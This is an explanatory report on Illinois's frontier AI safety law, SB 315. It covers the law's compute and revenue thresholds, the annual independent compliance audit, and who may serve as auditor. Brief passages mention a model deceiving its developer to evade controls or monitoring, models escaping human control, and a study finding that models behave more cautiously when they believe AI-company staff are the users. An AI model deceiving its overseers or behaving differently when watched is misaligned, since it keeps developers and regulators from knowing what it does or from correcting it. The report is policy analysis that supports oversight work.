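# Illinois SB 315 and its annual independent audits of frontier AI developers

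## What the Illinois law requires and what an audit is

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Much of it resembles earlier laws in California and New York, but the audit requirement is new. Every year, each of the largest AI developers must have an outside organisation check whether the company has followed the Act's safety rules and its own published ones. The developer chooses and pays the organisation. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require such a check annually.

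Pritzker presented the law as a stand-in for federal action, saying at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Capitol News Illinois). His office described the audits as outside evaluations of AI safety practices by auditors without financial conflicts of interest, according to StateScoop's *Illinois governor signs AI safety law requiring audits of frontier models*. *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026), from the radio station KOGO, describes the auditors as "qualified experts without financial conflicts of interest".

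The Act has a requirement for each half of that phrase. The auditor must have demonstrated competence for the job, and neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor may charge an ordinary fee, as long as it does not depend on the result. It is debatable whether an auditor who relies on such fees for income is free of financial conflict, but the governor's office used the words in this sense.

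### The models and the dangers

The Act covers frontier models, the usual name in AI policy for the most capable general-purpose systems. Legislators based the threshold on training compute so that a company could check it without first agreeing on what "capable" means. A developer trains a model by running it over enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. The threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

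The count includes later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The model must also be general-purpose, with broad training data and many possible uses, so a system that can only forecast the weather falls outside the Act however large it is.

Most of the Act's duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. (Dougherty's article mistakenly gives $1 million.) The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing, with no meaningful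 human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for general-purpose models of any size. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

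This is much narrower than some of the talk at the signing. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, said the harms were not theoretical, because there had already been an AI-inspired mass shooting and attackers had used AI systems against a municipal water and drainage utility. A shooting inspired by a chatbot fits none of the three routes, however many people die. The attack on the utility would fit only if the model had acted without meaningful human supervision and the possible damage had been large enough. Attorney General Kwame Raoul kept closer to the text, listing cyberattacks, the creation or release of certain weapons, and models that evade control in ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) mentions everyday complaints about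 AI, such as bias, inaccuracy and the effect on schools, which are a matter for other laws.

The scheme centres on the safety framework, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework", where a developer sets out its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten subjects that the developer must address, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the protection of unreleased model weights against theft, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer largely decides what to say about each subject. For example, a company would address the subject of safeguards whether it wrote that it will withhold any model that passes a certain test of biological knowledge or that it will release such a model with extra filters.

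### The duties

The full set of duties falls on large frontier developers, meaning those that had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Such a company must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarising the company's assessments of catastrophic risk;
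- send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened, and within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- refrain from silencing or punishing employees in safety roles who report dangers or violations, and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company;
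- hire an outside auditor every year.

Frontier developers below the revenue line have a shorter list: a basic transparency report, incident reports and most of the whistleblower protections.

Developers often use a model in-house, for writing code or for research, before they offer it to anyone else. A transparency report is due only at release, but the quarterly summaries regularly inform the state about this earlier in-house use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

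Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm to have already happened: death or injury after an intruder gained access to a model's weights, death or injury after the developer lost control of a model, or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Under that wording, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

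The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the duties begin then. The safety framework and the audit become compulsory on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives these dates correctly, but some other sources do not. Dougherty gives 2028 for the whole law. Perez, writing for the trade publication MeriTalk, dates the framework duty a year too early. The table in Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection a year too late.

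### The two state offices

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security ("the Agency"), which normally prepares the state for disasters, administers the Act. It must set up a channel through which developers and the public can report incidents, and it receives the quarterly summaries on internal use. It also keeps a register of large frontier developers, each of which must file a yearly disclosure statement with its offices, principal owners and contact people, and pay its share of the scheme's running costs. By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, the Agency must report to the General Assembly and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies, and recommend any changes to the Act.

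Only the Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, can sue a developer for breaking the main duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both the Attorney General and the Agency receive incident reports and redacted copies of the audit reports, but neither office carries out the audit.

### A compliance audit and a model evaluation

The Act requires an "independent audit of compliance", in which the auditor examines the company rather than probing the model for dangerous behaviour. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls this a "compliance audit", which is more exact than the terms used in other sources. Perez reports that the governor's office promised safety audits "of covered AI systems", and StateScoop's report of the same announcement refers to "outside evaluations". Read alone, those phrases could suggest that the auditor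 tests the model itself.

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that before every release, its biosecurity team will test the model and a named executive will approve the results in writing. The auditor requests the test records and approvals for that year's four releases and finds that one approval is dated three days after the model went public. This is a departure from the framework, and the auditor has found it by reading records, without testing the model. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which are the procedures and named responsibilities it uses to make sure its rules are followed, so the auditor would next ask how the release could go ahead without the approval.

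A model evaluation of the same system would test the model itself, and the date on the executive's approval would not affect the result. A tester might ask the model two hundred questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses, have virologists mark the answers, and compare the score with that of biology graduates who had only a search engine. The tester would learn whether the model gives more help than a person could get elsewhere.

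A company can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. The late approval in the example is a breach even if the model turns out to be harmless. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, described the opposite case to Dougherty: a developer may promise to do A, B, C and D, do all of it, and have the auditor confirm it, and the model is "still a risky thing to have out in the world". He still called the law a huge step forward, and he thinks the next step would be more outside evaluation of the models themselves, with a judgment on whether they are ready for release. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

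Evaluations have a smaller role in the Act than audits. A developer must describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state in its transparency reports how far "third-party evaluators" were involved. These evaluators have a different task from the auditor's, and the Act sets no minimum for their work. A developer that used very little outside testing would meet the reporting duty by saying so. The auditor uses an evaluation mainly as evidence of whether the promised test took place and whether the published summary matches the results.

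Industry critics worried that the auditor would have too much to judge. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a legislative committee in May that the bill would have private actors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Either she or Wisor could be right, depending on how specific the developer's framework is. A promise to run a particular test before release leaves the auditor little to decide. But if the developer has promised "appropriate" safeguards, someone has to decide what was appropriate, and an auditor who does that has begun to judge whether the model is safe.

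## Which companies must be audited, and from when

A company must hire an auditor if it meets both a computing power test and a revenue test. The biggest companies easily meet the revenue test. The computing power test is harder for outsiders to apply, and figures Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 suggest that this test misses some of the most capable models.

### The compute test

The audit requirement applies only to a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A model qualifies if its training takes more than 10^26 operations in total, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. For example, a model that takes 8×10^25 operations in its original training run and another 3×10^25 in reinforcement learning qualifies, because the total is 1.1×10^26.

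A company that starts a training run planned to use 2×10^26 operations probably falls under the Act on the first day, months before the run finishes. The text from the Illinois General Assembly covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, but it leaves some doubt because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with the necessary compute. The sponsor's other bill on the subject, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (HB 4705), avoided this problem by including anyone who "intends to use" that compute.

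It is also unclear whether a company that modifies another's model counts as a frontier developer. A bank might download a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, then use another 10^23 to fine-tune it. The count for a modified model includes the original run, so the bank's version is above the threshold. But a frontier developer is someone who trains such a model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the bank supplied only about a two-thousandth of the total. The more natural reading is that the bank is not a frontier developer. If it were, many large firms that do no AI research of their own would need an auditor.

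### The revenue test

The revenue test combines the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates for the preceding calendar year. A developer with $480 million and an affiliate with $40 million have a combined $520 million, which is above the $500 million threshold. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. California's SB 53 also sets a $500 million revenue threshold, according to the California State Assembly.

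Gross revenue means sales before costs, so a company can lose money and still qualify. The Act does not limit the figure to sales of AI or to sales in Illinois. A small AI laboratory owned by a supermarket group, for example, would have to include the group's grocery sales. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised $3 billion and sold $50 million worth of services is below the threshold, unless an investor controls it and has enough revenue to bring the combined total above the threshold.

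### When the duty begins

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that already has a frontier model will usually qualify on a 1 January, when a new year's revenue figure begins to count. A company can also qualify on any day if it already has the revenue and starts a large enough training run.

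| Company first qualifies | 90 days later | Audit duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| 1 December 2027 | 29 February 2028 | 29 February 2028 |
| 1 January 2028 | 31 March 2028 | 31 March 2028 |
| 1 January 2029 | 1 April 2029 | 1 April 2029 |

The 90 days apply only to the audit. A company that first qualifies on 1 January 2029 must have a published safety framework that same day.

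The Act is much vaguer about when an audit must end. A developer must "annually retain" (hire) an auditor, but the Act sets no date for the auditor to finish and doesn't specify what period the audit must cover. The only deadline is that the developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer whose duty begins on 1 January 2028 could arguably hire an auditor that December and receive the report well into 2029.

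This matters most in the first year, because the framework and audit duties begin on the same day. An auditor who started work in January 2028 could check that a framework exists and addresses the required subjects, but would find few records of the company following it under the Act. Doing the first audit late in 2028 and covering the whole year would make more sense. The auditor might also look back into 2027, since the audit covers all of Section 10 of the Act, and that section's rules on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements apply from 1 January 2027. The developer and the auditor will have to settle this between themselves. The Agency's first report to the General Assembly is due on 1 January 2029 and may well come out before any audit report.

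### Capable models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The Act uses the same figure, though Kaplan's article is not about Illinois. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit AI development based on pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, some of the models below 10^26 operations set performance records.

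Anthropic also appears to count the same way the Act does. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and quotes the company as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less".

"Most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum about training compute, notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models being above 10^26. He thinks Opus 5.5 is probably above it too, and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below. These are his guesses, but one model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer.

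The duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports apply only to a company's frontier models, not to its other models. For example, a company might have one model trained with 3×10^26 operations and a newer one trained with 9×10^25 that is better at writing software to break into computers. The company must assess the older model under its framework and summarise the results, but it has no such duty for the newer one. Because the auditor checks compliance with Section 10, the audit need not cover the newer model either.

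A company could write its framework to cover every model it makes. It is debatable whether the auditor would then have to check the promises about smaller models, since the Act requires compliance with a framework "that applies to" frontier models. The ban on misleading statements would help a little, because a large frontier developer may not make a materially false statement about its compliance with its framework, and that rule has no exception for statements about smaller models. A company that falsely announced it had tested a smaller model under its framework would be in breach.

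A strong model can stay under the threshold of 10^26 operations in several ways. One is through better training methods, which achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 needed 3×10^26 operations and that methods found since then make training about three times as efficient. A new model of the same ability would then need about 10^26, right at the threshold.

Reinforcement learning can also greatly improve a model's capabilities, even when its pretraining was no better than its predecessor's. Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The Act counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, which is an advantage over a limit based on pretraining alone. Kaplan warns that a pretraining limit could push developers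 towards more reinforcement learning, with its own safety risks. However, the Act still measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may partly be a product of this. The Act counts the compute used for the original training run and for later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but it does not mention the compute that a separate model used to produce training data. A developer could therefore use 3×10^26 operations to train a large model for its own use, distil it into a small one and sell only the small one. The framework and the quarterly summaries on internal use would still cover the large model, but the small one, which the public uses, might have no transparency report.

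backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Illinois has an easier task because it only needs to identify a handful of well-known companies, rather than find secret projects, and one large model is enough to identify each company. The threshold works reasonably well for choosing companies, but much less well for choosing which of their models the auditor examines.

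HB 4705 would have let the Attorney General correct this. By 1 January 2028, and every year after, the Attorney General would have had to assess new evidence and could then have updated the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by rule. The definition of a frontier model was meant to cover models actually at the frontier of AI development, whatever numerical threshold that required. This would have created some uncertainty for companies, since the definition could have changed every year. Didech tried to limit that uncertainty by requiring the Attorney General to consider whether a company could work out its status before training a model, whether the test was simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result.

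A compute threshold does well on the first two of those points and badly on the third. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3×10^26 operations, at least three times what he now thinks likely. To explain the difference, he has to revise his assumptions about the number format Anthropic used, how busy its chips were and how much data it trained on. Almost all of this information is available only to the developer, and the Act does not require developers to publish their compute.

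The final Act leaves the definitions to the legislature, which the Agency can advise in its annual reports from 2029. California has a similar arrangement that starts two years sooner. *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the first recommendations on the same three definitions.

### The companies likely to qualify

The companies most likely to need audits are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Google's parent company and Meta each have annual revenue well over $100 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have revenue many times the $500 million threshold. xAI meets the threshold because SpaceX's revenue counts under the affiliate rule.

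How much compute they use is less certain, since companies rarely publish it, but cost is no obstacle to reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a chip can perform a thousand trillion operations a second, achieves 40% of that in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. On these assumptions, a training run at the threshold would cost about 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

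Anthropic will probably qualify even if every model it has released so far is below the threshold. It has delayed a large training run until January 2027, and starting that run would be enough to qualify. Nesov expects the run to use about 1.5×10^27 operations, fifteen times the threshold.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily meet the revenue test, but it is unclear whether each has trained its own model using more than 10^26 operations. The same is true of large Chinese developers such as Alibaba. The Act does not exempt foreign companies, although Illinois might find it hard to enforce an audit against one with no office or customers in the state. It does not exempt universities either, whereas HB 4705 excluded academic research. Some large universities have more than $500 million in revenue, so they fall outside the audit requirement only because the compute needed to train such a model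 is too expensive.

A well-funded start-up could cross the compute threshold, at a cost of $140 million, long before it had $500 million in sales. It would then be a frontier developer with the shorter list of duties and no audit requirement.

### Disclosure statements, fees and the list of filers

Companies' own filings should provide the first firm evidence of who qualifies. From 1 January 2027, a year before the audit duty begins, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the Agency and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's business names, its principal address, any offices in Illinois, and three contacts, the first of whom must answer the government's questions about the Act.

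The company must also name certain owners. A private company lists everyone who holds 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. A public company lists only holders of 50% or more, and many public companies have no such holder. The company renews the statement every year, or sooner if the ownership of the model or any other important fact changes.

None of these items shows whether a company meets the compute test. However, the statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency", which seems to allow the Agency to ask for more. If the Agency asked how much compute went into each model, the state would have its first direct evidence of which companies the law covers.

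Each developer's fee, which is separate from the auditor's, is its "pro rata share" of the Agency's estimated costs for the year, plus any shortfall from earlier years. If the Agency expected to spend $2 million and five companies filed, an equal split would be $400,000 each. If it then spent $2.3 million, it would add the missing $300,000 to later bills. The Act does not specify whether shares should be equal or based on something such as revenue, in which case Google would owe much more than a company just above the threshold.

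A company that fails to file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day ($365,000 over a full year) on top of any fees it owes. The Agency can impose the penalty after notice and a hearing, without the Attorney General. At the rate in You's estimate, Anthropic spends more than $100 million a day on compute, so the daily penalty is about a thousandth of a percent of that. The penalty applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model". The Act never defines this term, which is a drafting error, but a court would probably take it to mean a large frontier developer's frontier model.

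The Agency must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the Act sets no date for the first list. A company could be missing from the list because it does not qualify or because it has not complied, and readers will have no way to tell which.

Companies must file in the form specified on the Agency's website. As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the filing duty was due to begin, press coverage of the Act had not mentioned such a form, though the Agency may have posted one without announcing it.

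## Who may conduct the audit

A large frontier developer chooses its own auditor and does not need state approval for the choice. Section 10(d) of the Act limits the choice only in a few lines on competence, financial interests and pay, and it does not define "financial interest".

### Competence, interests and pay

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises this as competence "in frontier model safety", which is stricter than the text. The auditor must be competent at auditing a company's compliance, but can bring in technical knowledge from outside. An accounting firm with no AI researchers on its permanent staff could therefore qualify if it had contracted with some for earlier work, while a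 group of AI researchers who had never audited anything might not.

The Act doesn't specify how much experience is enough. A firm that hired two safety researchers in October 2027 could argue in January 2028 that it had experience employing such researchers. The word "demonstrated" suggests a track record, but nobody will have one in this exact kind of audit when the first audits begin. Related work, such as computer security audits or reviews of a developer's risk reports, will probably have to count instead.

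The ban on financial interests prevents a developer from hiring a firm that owns part of it or a firm that it partly owns.

The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on what the auditor finds. For example, the developer could not hold back $500,000 of a $2 million fee until the auditor delivers a clean report, but it could pay a flat fee of $3 million, even if that were far above the going rate. The developer could also drop an auditor after a critical report and hire a more lenient one the next year, because the rule does not cover the decision to renew. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient. Researchers studied this problem in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

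Under the Act, a developer "may" pay for the audit, so someone else could pay instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start. Such a fund could pay for an Illinois audit, although the developer would still have to hire the auditor.

### What the Act leaves out

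The Act creates no licence or register for auditors. It does not require a developer to tell the state which auditor it has hired before the report arrives, though the Agency might ask for this in the yearly disclosure statement.

The Act does not stop an auditor from selling other services to a developer it audits. A firm could help a developer write its safety framework in March and start auditing compliance with it in September. The Attorney General might object that such an audit is not "independent", a word the Act uses but does not define.

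SB 315 does not require auditors to rotate, so the same person could lead a developer's audits indefinitely. It also sets no waiting period for former employees, so a member of a developer's safety team could resign and begin auditing former colleagues within days. An auditor could also negotiate a job with the developer while writing the report. By contrast, US federal law restricts the consulting that financial auditors of listed companies can sell to those clients, requires the lead partner to step aside after five years, and makes auditors wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at the client.

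Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed similar protections for AI six months before Pritzker signed the Act. They wanted waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. They also proposed an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. The Act includes only a form of disclosure, which requires the audit report to list conflicts of interest.

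The Act penalizes only developers, so an auditor who signs a careless report owes nothing under it, although other laws on fraud or breach of contract might apply. A developer that hires an unqualified or conflicted auditor takes a bigger risk, because the Attorney General could argue that it failed to obtain the required audit and seek civil penalties under the Act. But the state could bring that case only afterward, and developers have no procedure for getting a binding answer beforehand on whether an auditor is acceptable.

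There are reasons to leave the rules loose at the start. The people who best understand how frontier developers work have often worked for one, and a two-year waiting period would exclude many of them from the first audits. A licensing scheme would also have needed examiners who understood how to do these audits before anyone had done one. These are much weaker arguments against the ban on selling other services, which would cost a large accounting firm some business but would not reduce the number of competent people available.

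### What counts as a financial interest

A financial interest "in" a company ordinarily means a stake in it, such as shares, options or a loan. The phrase could also cover anyone who stands to lose money if the company does badly. That reading can't be completely right, because the Act allows auditors to be paid, and every paid auditor would lose a client if the developer collapsed. Whether the phrase covers anything beyond a stake, and how much, is still very much open to argument.

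| Relationship | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The audit firm owns shares in the developer | Plainly illegal |
| The developer owns part of the audit firm | Plainly illegal |
| Members of the audit team own shares in the developer | Open, but the report must disclose the conflict |
| The audit firm resells the developer's products or has an alliance with it | Open |
| The developer's investors or employees donate to a non-profit auditor | Probably legal |
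| The developer itself donates to a non-profit auditor | Open |
| The audit firm also audits the parent company's accounts | Probably legal |

The text published by the Illinois General Assembly applies the ban to "the third party", which most naturally means the organisation. It covers individuals separately, by requiring the report to disclose the conflicts of "any personnel involved in the audit". That disclosure would be less necessary if one employee's shares disqualified the whole firm. But a lead auditor with $2 million of the developer's shares would hardly be independent in the ordinary sense, and the Attorney General could challenge the audit on that ground. A ban on every indirect holding would be unworkable, because Google's parent company and Meta are in most broad index funds and almost any firm with a pension plan would be excluded.

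Anthropic's partnership with the consulting company Accenture shows how hard commercial alliances are to classify. The two companies announced in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, though it would prefer pooled or government money. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

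This arrangement is for model evaluation. If Accenture also wanted to do the Illinois audit, its eligibility would depend on how broadly "financial interest" is read. Anthropic may pay Accenture for services, and buying a lot of software from Anthropic does not give Accenture a stake in it. The announced billions are for building capacity, not for buying each other's shares. Accenture could therefore be the auditor on the narrow reading, but on the wider one, a consultancy that helps clients install AI has a financial interest in the reputation of the company that makes it. The case against a firm would be stronger if it earned commission on each subscription it sold, because its income would then depend on the developer's sales.

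Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard than the narrow reading. It rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's size helps it avoid financial dependence. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. The same contract would make up most of the budget of any non-profit in the field.

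Non-profits raise a different problem because many depend on donations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes auditing, takes money from several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of its funding, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and two other companies have offered it free use of their models. An employee's donation gives neither AVERI nor the employer a stake in the other. The same is true of a donation from one of the developer's investors, because the non-profit doesn't acquire the investor's financial interest in the developer. Gifts and free computing from the developer itself are harder to judge. They don't create ownership, but they aren't payment for an audit either, and the developer can stop them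 at any time.

The firm that audits the accounts of Google's parent company would probably be eligible to audit Google's AI safety practices. The Act permits payment for services and doesn't limit those services to the AI audit, so the firm's fee for auditing the accounts probably wouldn't disqualify it. Federal rules forbid the firm to own the parent's shares, so in that respect it would have less of a conflict of interest than most candidates. The main concern is that auditing the accounts of a very large group can bring in tens of millions of dollars a year, and a firm might hesitate to risk that income by writing a harsh report on a much smaller job.

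### The accounting firms and the specialists

In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI said people broadly expect that developers could use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). He said they might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI.

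The Big Four have by far the most capacity, with hundreds of thousands of staff each. They also have long experience with most of the work in a compliance audit, such as sampling records, testing internal controls and writing conclusions they can defend later. Because they audit listed companies, they already have systems for tracking which shares their employees own.

Accountants are weaker on the technical side. The law firm Cooley points out that an AI audit involves judgments about model safety and whether safeguards work, which clients won't know from financial or privacy audits. For example, a developer might promise in its safety framework to make a serious attempt, before each release, to get the model to help with a biological weapon. An accountant can confirm that the test took place on 3 May and that the testers logged forty hours, but it takes a specialist to see that they used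 only simple prompts that any determined attacker would have improved on within an hour.

It is less clear how much the four firms want this work. Wisor was describing what others expect. In an interview with Kahn (2026) for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who co-founded AVERI, said only that accounting firms "could" enter the business. None of the four is among the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI named in autumn 2026.

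METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has probably done the work most similar to these audits. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of an Anthropic risk report. METR's reviewers read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is much closer to an audit than questioning a chatbot. METR's work has advanced considerably since *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier post that described its work with AI companies as "informal" pilots. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees.

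METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The projects it planned to fund included risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents, but not compliance audits. A developer about to hand over unredacted safety documents would also want to know that METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in the year, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information.

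METR's independence is disputed because of personal ties to AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. But Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

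None of these ties is plainly a financial interest, so METR remains eligible under the Act. The audit report would have to disclose them if they amounted to conflicts for members of the audit team. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The staffing objection matters in Illinois, but the objection about authority matters less because the Act guarantees the auditor access and makes the Attorney General responsible for enforcement.

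Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. In August 2026 its researchers reported that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who they believe the user is, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. This finding is valuable for evaluating models, but an Illinois auditor would need it mainly to judge whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework.

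AVERI is unlikely to conduct the audits, despite Wisor's suggestion. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI was not interested in conducting audits itself, although it plans some pilot audits. By January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years.

A joint team would solve much of the skills problem. Brundage described to Kahn "dream teams" that would combine people from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security by trying to break in, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. The Act suits such teams because it counts experience of "contracting with" experts. An accounting firm could check the approvals and test records, hire three or four specialists to judge the tests, and sign the report.

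The ban on financial interests fits joint teams less well, because it applies to the party the developer retains. If the developer hires only the accounting firm, which then subcontracts to a laboratory that owns shares in the developer, it is unclear whether anyone has broken the rule. The accounting firm could avoid this uncertainty by holding every subcontractor to the same conditions.

### Whether enough qualified auditors exist

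A common objection to compulsory audits is that too few people can do them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs experts to match every role in the development team. Kahn adds that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge, and that those who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

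The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the objection weak. It argues that the delay until 2028 gives auditors enough time, that checking whether a company follows its own framework is a fairly modest task, and that the law itself will encourage people to develop the expertise. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also assumes roughly a year and a half of preparation. The audit duty begins just under 18 months after the signing, and nearly 13 of those months remained in early December 2026.

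There will also be few audits, since only about five companies are likely to need one at first. If each audit took ten people six months, all five would require the equivalent of 25 people working for a year. The Big Four could easily supply the accountants, which leaves perhaps ten specialists to find. Chiodo's standard of matching every role makes sense for a full examination of a developer's safety, but it is more than an auditor needs to check whether a company kept its promises.

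Enough specialists are already at work to make ten seem realistic. Besides METR, Anthropic is using Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo alone is sending six people for four months. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients.

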